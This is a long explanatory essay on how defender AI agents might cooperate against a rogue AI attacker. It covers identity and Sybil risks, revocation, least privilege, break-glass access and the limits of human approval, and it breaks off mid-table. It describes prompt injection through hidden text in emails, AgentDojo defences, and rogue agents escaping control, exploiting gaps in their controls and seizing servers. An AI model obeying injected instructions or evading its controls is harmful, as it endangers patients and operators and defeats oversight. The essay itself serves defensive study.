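The 3f + 1 rule assumes that the group knows who its members are. In Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, the attacker breaks this assumption by joining many times under different names. Suppose ten loyal defenders run an open group and a rogue AI adds five fake members. A group of 15 can tolerate only four traitors, so five fakes defeat the guarantee. Eleven fakes could win a simple majority vote.

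Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. Copies of an AI make these attacks especially easy, since one company can run hundreds of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Giving each verified company one vote, however many agents it runs, would help, because setting up a convincing company takes longer than starting another copy. But whoever certifies the companies decides who gets a vote, and a thief who stole the certifier's key could create voters at will, much as a thief with a central command's shared key could issue false orders.

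Genuine defenders can also behave like a single voter if they all run the same model. Suppose each of ten defenders has an independent 5% chance of falling for an attacker's instructions. The chance that at least four do, enough to break the rule, is about 1 in 1,000. If they all run the same model and one hidden instruction works on every copy, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20. The group would be about 50 times more likely to fail, even though every defender had a separate owner and a valid signature.

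In a group of ten, no more than three members should run the same model, so that a flaw in one model doesn't defeat the group. This means the group needs at least four models. The same limit applies to anything else members share, such as a cloud provider or a software update. Attestation can help by revealing that seven supposedly different defenders run the same software. Using four models doesn't guarantee independence, since a prompt that fools one model sometimes fools others, but it removes the most obvious weakness.

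### Declaring an agent hostile

When a defender's key is stolen or the defender turns hostile, the others need to stop trusting it. The decision to withdraw its credentials, called revocation, could rest with the agent's owner, the body that issued the credentials, or each defender that deals with the agent. The owner usually knows most about the agent but may be asleep or may have lost control of its systems. An issuer can warn everyone, but an attacker who takes over the issuer can also disable everyone. Each defender can safely block an agent on its own systems, but the agent can still try elsewhere.

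Common IDs for AI agents would help online services combine their reports about an agent. In a scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service blocks it and reports its ID to the company that runs it, which sees several complaints about the same agent and can shut it down. The company might not respond, so the services still need to be able to act alone.

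Cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov, and the workshop's report lists revocation among the areas that need more work. *Incident Response for Credential Ecosystems*, a set of notes from an OpenWallet Foundation Labs open-source project on digital credentials, explains why revocation tends to fail under pressure. People take time to process requests, and some computers keep using an old list of valid credentials after others have updated theirs. Until every computer has the new list, one defender may accept a hostile agent's orders while another rejects them.

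Attackers can also exploit fast revocation. A rogue AI could use a stolen key to misbehave in a defender's name until the others expel the real defender, or it could accuse every strong defender of being hostile. Chan and colleagues warn that misused IDs could lead to false accusations against users, and say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

The group could require several signatures before expelling a member. With ten defenders and up to three traitors, it should require at least four, so that the traitors can't expel anyone by themselves, and no more than seven, so that they can't protect one another by refusing to sign. Requiring more signatures within that range takes longer but gives loyal members more chance to spot forged evidence. Until the group decides, any defender could stop taking orders from the suspect but keep reading its warnings, which would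 limit the damage if the accusation was false.

Even a justified revocation can hurt innocent parties. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones that Dutch government websites relied on. If a defence group had to reject its main credential issuer during an attack, its loyal members would lose their credentials too.

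Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for revocation. If they last ten minutes, a thief who can't renew a stolen one has at most ten minutes to use it, even if no warning gets through. But an attacker who keeps the issuer offline for longer than that leaves every honest defender without a valid credential. Credentials that last a day would keep working through a shorter outage, but a thief could also use a stolen one for up to a day. Defenders could use both kinds, with long-lived credentials for sharing warnings and short-lived ones for dangerous requests such as cutting a link.

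Offline keys make recovery easier. The contractor can keep a master key on a device that never connects to a network and use it only to cancel stolen keys and approve new ones. A rogue AI that controls all the contractor's online systems can't copy the master key or forge its signature. Somebody has to fetch the device, so the method works better for restoring a defender's identity than for answering an urgent request. The device should also show exactly what it is about to sign; otherwise an intruder could trick its user into approving a false key.

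A separate channel lets the power company check the request with a person. Its staff could call the contractor on a phone line that doesn't depend on the suspect network, using a number from the contract rather than one in the agent's message. AI can imitate a voice, so the two companies would also need a code agreed on in person. The staff might learn that the contractor's manager never approved the request, or that the agent got its warning from a strange repair ticket. The call would be less helpful if the manager only repeated what the agent had said.

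## How much permission should a defender AI hold in advance?

Even when the power company has confirmed that a warning is genuine, its defender AI can't cut the link without the company's permission. Granting that permission long before an attack saves time in an emergency, but it also lets anyone who hijacks the defender cut the link. Granting it only when an attack begins reduces that risk between attacks but slows the response.

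### Least privilege

The usual advice in computer security is to grant as little permission as possible. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program can't misuse access it lacks, so the rule limits the damage from accidents and attacks. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check when something goes wrong.

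The case for the rule is stronger for AI agents than for the software of 1975. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its designers can predict how it will use its access. An agent chooses its own steps, may misread an instruction, and may obey text that an attacker has hidden in an email.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its allies illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that handles a company's purchasing. For convenience, the company gives it broad access to email, contracts and finance, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, while the logs show only a trusted agent's actions. In another scenario, closer to defence, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and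 tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes records that investigators would need.

### Can an invoice agent join the defence?

Suppose a rogue AI breaks into a hospital that runs 50 AI agents, one of which reads suppliers' emails and drafts payments. That agent may run on the same model as the hospital's security agent and be just as good at spotting a stolen account. But it can't open the security logs or disconnect a computer, so it keeps drafting payments while the attack spreads.

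If the hospital let all 50 agents switch to defence whenever an alarm sounds, an attacker could misuse that permission by compromising any one of them. The invoice agent, for example, reads messages from strangers, and one might contain hidden text with a false emergency alert and an instruction to disconnect intensive care. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of the 50 is compromised is about 39%. If only two dedicated defenders held the permission, it would be about 2%. The 1% is an invented figure. If all the agents shared one model and its weaknesses, the chance would be 1% in either case, but the attacker would control 50 powerful agents instead of two.

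It may be safer for the hospital to stop the invoice agent and start a new one on the same computers, with an empty memory and a defender's permissions. The new agent would not have read the suppliers' emails, so it would not carry any instructions hidden in them, although it could still pick some up from logs that the attacker has tampered with. The hospital would get extra defenders quickly, but it would still have to decide how much permission to give each one.

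### What governments advise

CISA (2026) released the allied guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them for a powerful action. They want the system to check an agent's permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission decision made hours earlier. They also say that agents should never be able to change their own privileges, and that an agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person.

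The guidance does not discuss reassigning an agent to new work in an emergency. Just-in-time credentials would make that easier, but the agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Disconnecting a hospital ward is risky and sensitive, so a hospital that followed this advice strictly would have no defender AI able to do it.

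American agencies published more specific advice on 16 October, after escapes by AI agents over the summer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover control incidents and also near-misses, which are events that fall short of a control incident but carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

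The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "significant uninstructed actions" that break an operator's controls, so it leaves out anything an adversary directed the agent to do. If an attacker used prompt injection to make the hospital's defender disconnect a ward, the agencies would count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this definition a blind spot. He adds that the summer's victims fall outside the document's main audience because they were not training or testing agents when the incidents hit them. The agencies have some reason to separate agents that go wrong by themselves from agents that have been attacked, since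 older rules already cover attacks. In both cases, the hospital's first response is to cut off the agent's access.

Much of the agencies' advice is about restricting or stopping agents, through least privilege, strict lists of the network addresses an agent may contact, and ways to shut an agent down quickly. They tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit gaps in these controls often, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination. Defender AIs with different owners would therefore need an approved channel before an attack.

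The National Law Review's summary of all ten practices covers drills, shutdowns, credential withdrawal and checks before a restart, but lists no procedure for giving a defender extra access in an emergency. The agencies do ask operators to write a policy for responding to defined scenarios and to enforce it with software. A company could use that policy to state when its defender may receive extra access.

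Legal analysts at the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, a company whose defender caused damage with emergency powers might struggle to find official advice that supported its decision. NIST plans further guidance that will cover incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed containing an agent based on its permissions.

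### What restriction costs in tests

Researchers have measured how much less useful work an agent does when they restrict it. Many use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its 97 tasks involve email, a bank account, workplace chat and travel bookings. Testers hide an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, then record how many tasks the agent completes and how often it obeys the attacker.

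*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a defence called CaMeL, which divides the agent's work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted documents and extracts facts, such as an address, but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each fact came from and checks a rule before each action. For example, it might refuse to send a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email. Instructions hidden in a document can still corrupt a fact, but they can't add a step to the plan.

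In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The restriction therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

*Progent: Programmable Privilege Control for LLM Agents* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps a single agent and checks each of its actions against a list of rules, such as one that lets the agent send money only to certain accounts. Without these rules, about 40% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. With hand-written rules, the revised paper reports that none did, with little loss of useful work. A language model can also write the rules from the user's request, which saves labour but makes the protection depend on that model's judgement.

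These results are encouraging for office tasks such as handling invoices, but they are weaker evidence about defence. People can write rules for office tasks because they know roughly what the tasks will be. An investigator often can't plan ahead in the way CaMeL requires, because the choice of which log to open next depends on what the last one contained, and the attacker may have written part of it. A defender under the same restrictions might lose far more than one task in 12, though AgentDojo doesn't test this.

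A developer can also train a model to respect its limits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model it released in November 2026, went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, even without the safety instructions it receives in normal use. The figure for its predecessor was 5.51%, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. External limits would still be worth having even if OpenAI's own figures hold in real use. If a defence used 1,200 agents, about as many as used the main message board in July, and each did a single run, roughly one could be expected to go out of bounds.

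### Breaking the glass

Break-glass access, named after the pane that covers some fire alarms, is extra access that stays locked until someone opens it in an emergency, and each use is recorded. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* describes a similar arrangement in shops, where outsiders can't come in through the emergency exit and insiders may use it only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder called part of this idea a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access, which leaves room for human judgement and discourages abuse. American health-privacy rules already require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching patients' electronic records in an emergency.

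For the hospital's defender AI, it could work as follows:

1. Before any attack, the hospital decides what the emergency access covers, such as disconnecting up to 20 computers, and tests it in a drill. It locks the credentials in a digital vault that the defender can't open alone.
2. When the defender detects an attack, it sends the vault a request that names the computers, the time it needs and its evidence.
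3. A person, or a rule that the hospital wrote beforehand, checks the evidence against records that the defender can't alter.
4. The vault issues a credential that works only on those computers and only for an hour.
5. A separate system logs each action and alerts the hospital's managers immediately.
6. The credential expires. Staff then reconnect the computers, change any exposed passwords and check whether the emergency was real.

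The third step is likely to be the slowest if somebody has to wake up and read the evidence. For the most dangerous actions, the vault could require approval from two people. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one.

An attacker can fake an emergency so that the hospital itself releases the emergency credential. A hijacked defender would then hold its greatest powers just when staff expected it to do something drastic, so the credential should be narrow in scope and expire quickly. Overuse can also weaken the safeguard over time. If ordinary permissions are so tight that staff need emergency access every week, they will stop reviewing each use carefully, and emergency access will become standing access in practice.

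The vault also has to work when the network is down. In October 2021 a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed them further. A defender whose emergency credentials sit on the network under attack could likewise be unable to reach them.

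Whether break-glass access is worthwhile depends on how likely a hijacking is and how much delay costs. Suppose a company gives its defender standing access, which is available at all times, and this creates a 1% chance each year of a hijacking that costs $100m. The expected cost is $1m a year. Break-glass access cuts the chance to 0.1% and the expected cost of hijacking to $0.1m a year, but the delay adds $5m of damage in each emergency. With one emergency every ten years, the delay costs another $0.5m a year, for a total of $0.6m.

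A company can also combine the two. Its defender might hold standing access to small, easily reversed actions, such as blocking one address for an hour, and use break-glass access for anything larger. If this raised the yearly chance of the $100m loss to 0.2% but cut the cost of delay to $2m per emergency, the combination would be the cheapest choice.

| Access | Hijacking, per year | Delay, per year | Total |
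|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | $1m | $0 | $1m |
| Break-glass | $0.1m | $0.5m | $0.6m |
| Mixed | $0.2m | $0.2m | $0.4m |

All these figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the preference. Standing access becomes cheaper than pure break-glass access once delay costs more than $9m per emergency. If delay costs $5m per emergency, standing access is cheaper only when emergencies come more often than about once every five and a half years.

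An AI that spreads within minutes could easily push the cost of delay above $9m, but it would probably also be better at hijacking defenders. If both chances of hijacking rose fivefold, to 5% and 0.5%, standing access would be cheaper only when delay cost more than $45m per emergency. A fast and capable attacker is therefore a reason to grant standing access only if it would gain more from the defender's delay than from hijacking a defender that has standing access.

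### Permission from the model's developer

Even if the hospital grants its defender every permission it can, the model may still refuse to help, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. In February of that year, OpenAI had started a scheme to loosen provider safeguards for approved defenders.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to break into it. The wording alone doesn't show which, so the scheme relies on who is asking. Security researchers and teams who need the most permissive models can express interest in an invitation-only tier. Even approved users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

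Anthropic moved more slowly towards a formal scheme. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with protections that divert some risky cyber and biology requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the protections would also divert some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*). The less restricted Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying for that access, which Anthropic had just extended to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic was still working on a formal trusted-access programme and gave no launch date. By November it was offering vetted users extra capabilities through its Glasswing programme, according to IBTimes Australia.

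In August, after the July attack, OpenAI split access to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026) says Daybreak Blue is for general defence and Daybreak Red is for authorised security research with more advanced models. The Red tier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) describes as less likely to refuse high-risk tasks.

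GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first for a small group of Red customers. OpenAI rates it "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the company added identity and account checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking. By default, customers' software can send requests to the model only from approved networks. That makes a stolen account less useful, but a customer whose approved network is under attack may need to work from another one. Customers should therefore register a backup network in advance.

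Axios calls both companies kingmakers because they now help decide which defenders are well equipped. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

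A small hospital has less influence than NATO. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* tries to address this by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Exame reports that the subsidised access lasts six months. That is long enough for a hospital to find and repair many of its weaknesses, but it could still be attacked after the access ends.

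Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls do little against attackers who run open-weight models or build their own. They want researchers to develop AI agents with strong hacking skills, confine them to closed and audited practice networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. If the two kinds of agent could be kept separate, this would spread the benefits of offensive skill without giving every user the skill itself. The proposal would not have helped Hugging Face directly, since the company only needed to analyse its logs.

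There is still a case for restricting the strongest models. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as highly severe, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone who obtained the model before owners fixed such flaws could do great harm. As long as restricted models are better than open ones, restriction keeps a valuable tool from attackers, even if it also keeps it from some defenders.

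Developers could apply the break-glass method to their own filters. A victim would call a staffed emergency line, prove its identity and receive a day's access to a model that can read attack logs. The developer would keep a full record of that access for later review. The model would need far less ability to write exploits than GPT-6 Cyber has. The line would have to be open at weekends, since the attack on Hugging Face began early on a Saturday.

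## Can human approval keep pace with an automated attack?

Even with emergency access ready, a defender AI may have to wait for people to approve its actions. Suppose the hospital's defender AI finds a hostile program on a pharmacy computer early on a Saturday and asks to disconnect all 20 of the pharmacy's computers. Four people might have to agree, each guarding against a different mistake. The times in this example are invented.

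| Person | What they check | Mistake they guard against | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Whether the alert is real | Closing the pharmacy over a false alarm | 15 |
| Security manager | Whether the response is proportionate | One person or one hijacked AI doing great damage alone | 10 |
| Lawyer | Laws, contracts and evidence | Breaking a contract or losing records that investigators need | 30 |
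| Head of pharmacy | What depends on the computers | Patients missing their medicines | 20 |

The request takes 75 minutes if everybody answers the phone immediately. The Hacker News' *AI-Speed Attacks Are Forcing a Rethink of Incident Response* (2026) argues that most companies still follow a sequence like this, which assumes that defenders have time to build confidence before they act.

The hospital could avoid some of the waiting if its lawyer settled most of the legal questions in advance, for example by ruling that the AI may disconnect any computer if it saves the logs first. Legal 500 advises companies to test their containment and escalation procedures before they need them. The head of pharmacy is harder to leave out of the decision, because she may know that a technician is halfway through preparing a patient's chemotherapy.

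### Several organisations and a government

More people must approve the response if the attack is coming from the bakery's server. The bakery's owner must agree before anyone cleans it, which protects the bakery's data from strangers. The company that hosts the server must check that the complaint is genuine, or anybody could get a rival disconnected by inventing an attack. If the owner can't be found, the police may need a judge's approval, which stops the government from entering private machines on a weak suspicion.

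If each of these three parties independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all three do is only 51%. With ten parties, it is 11%. Asking everyone at once stops the delays from adding up, but it doesn't help when one party waits to see what another decides.

Governments have taken much longer than an hour to act. The FBI got its warrant to clean the Exchange servers 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. Reporting an attack to the government also doesn't give the victim permission to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. A hospital could send that notification without learning whether it may act.

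Suppliers can cause further delay, even inside the hospital's own network. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that model developers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of repair. They wanted contracts to cover notification and access to evidence, so that nobody has to negotiate these during an attack.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

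Most measurements of attack speed come from companies that sell security services. These companies benefit from alarming numbers, and their incident data mostly cover organisations that called for help. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* from Unit 42, the investigators at Palo Alto Networks, draws on more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025. Unit 42 acknowledges that its cases lean towards larger organisations and that it emphasised cases showing new trends.

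*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) studies 495 software flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) gives figures for criminal groups in 2025. The evidence on repairs comes from CyberScoop's report on Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations.

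| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First entry to spreading inside the network, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First entry to data theft, fastest quarter | 72 minutes or less | Unit 42 |
| First entry to data theft, median | 2 days | Unit 42 |
| First entry to detection, median | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Publication of a flaw to evidence of attacks, median | 80 days | Garrity |
| Time to patch a flaw fully, median | 43 days | CyberScoop, on Verizon |

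Even if the alert came the moment the attacker got in, an average criminal group would have begun to spread only four minutes after the hospital's lawyer received the request. The fastest quarter of thieves would have stolen the data before the head of pharmacy answered. A year earlier, the fastest quarter needed up to 285 minutes, which would have left the hospital more than three hours to spare.

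Half of the thefts took longer than two days, though, and a 75-minute approval would stop many of those if the hospital noticed the intruder immediately. But the typical victim in Mandiant's cases took two weeks to detect an attack, so faster approval would have saved very little of the total delay. Some AI incidents in 2026 also involved long delays. A security executive writing in TechRadar notes that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

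Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. This figure needs care because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, which leaves little to hand over. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

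These figures also mostly describe people using automated tools, since Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. SANS, a training company, estimates from its own analysis of other groups' research that AI is about 47 times faster than human benchmarks at gaining higher privileges and spreading between machines. An AI that issues commands very quickly can still carry out a fairly slow attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, took almost 13 hours to gain wide control of Hugging Face's servers.

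Quick approval can't help with flaws that attackers use before anyone else knows about them. Garrity found evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication for 23% of the exploited flaws. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. That mean and Garrity's median of 80 days can both be correct, because a few flaws that attackers exploit very early can pull a mean down without moving the median. The two companies also measure from different events.

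Even when a patch exists, defenders are slow to install it. CISA now tells US agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but the median repair time in Verizon's study rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The organisations studied had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack, down from 38%. Verizon mainly blames the number of flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says that defenders are working harder and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied over a billion repair records for the study. Even if a manager approved every patch instantly, staff would still have to test and install them.

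AI had not obviously sped up this race by mid-2026. In the first half of the year, attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

### Sixty requests an hour

The 75-minute figure is based on the hospital's staff having only one request to consider. Suppose a single approver takes 5 minutes per request, or 12 an hour, while the hospital's defender agents raise 60 an hour. After two hours, the agents have raised 120 requests and the approver has answered 24, leaving 96 in the queue. The next request must wait 96 × 5 = 480 minutes, or 8 hours, before the approver can consider it.

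Hiring more approvers is expensive. Sixty requests an hour create 300 minutes of work, so the hospital would need five people to keep up and a sixth for busy periods. Putting urgent requests first would help if the agents can identify them. But an attacker could delay the request that matters by triggering hundreds of decoys that look urgent.

If the hospital approves 90% of requests in advance because the actions are easy to undo, only 6 an hour reach the approver, who has time for 12, so requests no longer pile up. If they arrive at random moments, they wait about two and a half minutes on average before the approver starts on them. But if a larger attack raises the total to 600 requests an hour, 60 again reach the approver, and the hospital would have to approve more than 98% in advance for the approver to keep up.

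### Acting without waiting

Approval by category means that people approve a kind of action once, before any attack. The hospital might let its AI block outside addresses, hold suspicious emails and disconnect office laptops. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the companies that answered NIST's inquiry often asked for arrangements like this, with human oversight based on risk and a way to reverse an agent's actions.

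A category can be too broad, because actions that do little harm one at a time may do serious damage together. Disconnecting one laptop is a nuisance, but disconnecting 54 an hour would shut down the hospital's offices by lunchtime. A cap on the total would prevent this. The AI also has to be very reliable. A submission from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. With 54 automatic actions an hour, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes a mistake about every two hours. At 99.9% it makes one about every 19 hours, and at 99.999% about every 77 days.

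Another option is to let the AI act at once and have a person review the action afterwards. This suits a short attack, since two hours of requests create ten hours of reviewing that staff can spread over the following days. In a long attack, the reviews pile up just as the approvals did. Reviewers could check a random tenth of the actions, but a mistake outside the sample would last until somebody complained. Reviewers may also struggle to learn why the AI acted, because the same model can respond differently when they recreate the situation.

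Reviewing an action later works only if the hospital can reverse the harm as well as the action. It can reconnect the pharmacy in a minute, but a patient will still have missed Saturday's dose. It also can't take back confidential records it has sent to another defender.

A time limit on blocks reduces the harm from mistakes that nobody notices. Each block might end after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. But correct blocks end too, so an attacker can wait for them to expire. If the AI makes 54 blocks an hour, the approver soon gets 54 extension requests an hour, more than four times what one person can handle. Letting the AI extend its own blocks would remove the queue, but mistaken blocks could then continue without a person reviewing them.

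The hospital could also replace consent with a veto. The AI would announce what it planned to do and go ahead after ten minutes unless somebody objected. At 60 announcements an hour, ten would arrive every ten minutes. The approver has time to read two of them, so the AI would take the other eight actions without anyone having reviewed them. Silence might also mean that the approver is asleep or that the attacker has cut off their phone. A veto works better for rare and serious actions, when someone is on duty and has little else to read.

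### When people approve everything

An overloaded approver can also clear the queue by spending one minute on each request instead of five. The records would show that a human approved every action, although the human had barely looked at any of them.

People tend to trust automated advice even when they have time to check it, a habit known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 by asking students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

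Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to just under half. Security analysts in the middle of an attack might be more suspicious than these radiologists, but they would probably also be more tired and hurried.

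An approver can also dismiss correct warnings, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June 2026 when it let the ExploitGym run continue. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* warns that broad detection rules wear staff out with alerts about legitimate behaviour, while narrow rules miss new kinds of failure.

Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays screeners check. The hospital could mix a few deliberately bad requests into the queue and count how many the approver rejects. This would add work, so it makes sense only after the hospital has cut the queue to what one person can read properly. The hospital could also show the approver the evidence before the AI's recommendation, which might encourage them to form their own view.

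### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

Acting too quickly can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file to help its software recognise new attack techniques. The file made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

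CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attack techniques. It released full versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind, but neither precaution covered these files. An automated checker had approved the faulty file because of a bug in the checker. According to CrowdStrike's review, the company had trusted the checker and the success of earlier files. A person asked to approve the release might well have said yes for the same reasons.

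The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians often had to visit them one by one and delete the file by hand. Being able to withdraw a file can therefore make sending it look safer to approve in advance than it is.

If CrowdStrike had first released the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed and the company would have had a clear reason to stop. The other 99% would have waited a little longer for protection, a delay that matters if an attack is already spreading. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages and lets customers control when they receive them.

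Joint defence could repeat this failure on a larger scale if thousands of defender AIs acted on the same mistaken warning within a minute. Slow approval happens to give some protection against this. A company whose staff had to approve each CrowdStrike file would have escaped the crash if nobody had approved the faulty one during those 78 minutes. Defenders could build in the same protection by having a few members act on a shared warning first and the others follow if nothing breaks.

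### Stopping quickly and restarting slowly

Participants in NIST's workshop, which drew more than 400 people, also warned that automated attacks and failures by AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. NIST's summary concludes that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, and makes updating them a priority. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), agents can start to contain an attack almost immediately, but most existing controls assume that a human is involved or that the AI has a narrow task.

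NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response but has set no deadlines. One part of the revision would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions. The slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) show that the last revision, in 2025, came 13 years after the one before it, so hospitals would be unwise to wait for the next.

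The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies treat stopping and starting differently. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that operators should have shutdown policies ready for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitoring that breaks down or is tampered with. They should start or resume work only once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. When a company is testing AI agents, an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours of computing. A hospital could apply the same rule to office laptops by letting the AI disconnect them and having a person reconnect them.

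The rule fits the pharmacy less well, because stopping its computers can hurt patients. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends shutting down only the affected components and having people take over their work. In the pharmacy, the AI could disconnect the one infected computer immediately and ask for approval before acting on the other 19, while staff dispensed medicines from paper records. This would work only if the pharmacy still had paper records and staff had practised using them.

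## Why might owners keep their AIs out of a common defence?

A defender AI may have a warning it can trust, permission to act and people awake to approve its plans, but still not help others because its owner would rather stay out. Suppose several hospitals are trying to trace a rogue AI and ask others for help on a Friday evening. At one hospital, the AI assistant sees that half of the computers will be idle until Monday and that last week's logs may show where the rogue AI has been. It tells the director that lending the computers and sharing the logs would probably shorten the attack, but she refuses. An intent-aligned assistant, which tries to do what its principal wants, accepts her answer and leaves the computers idle.

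The director may have good reasons, and most of them have at least a partial remedy.

| Reason | The director's worry | What might change her answer |
|---|---|---|
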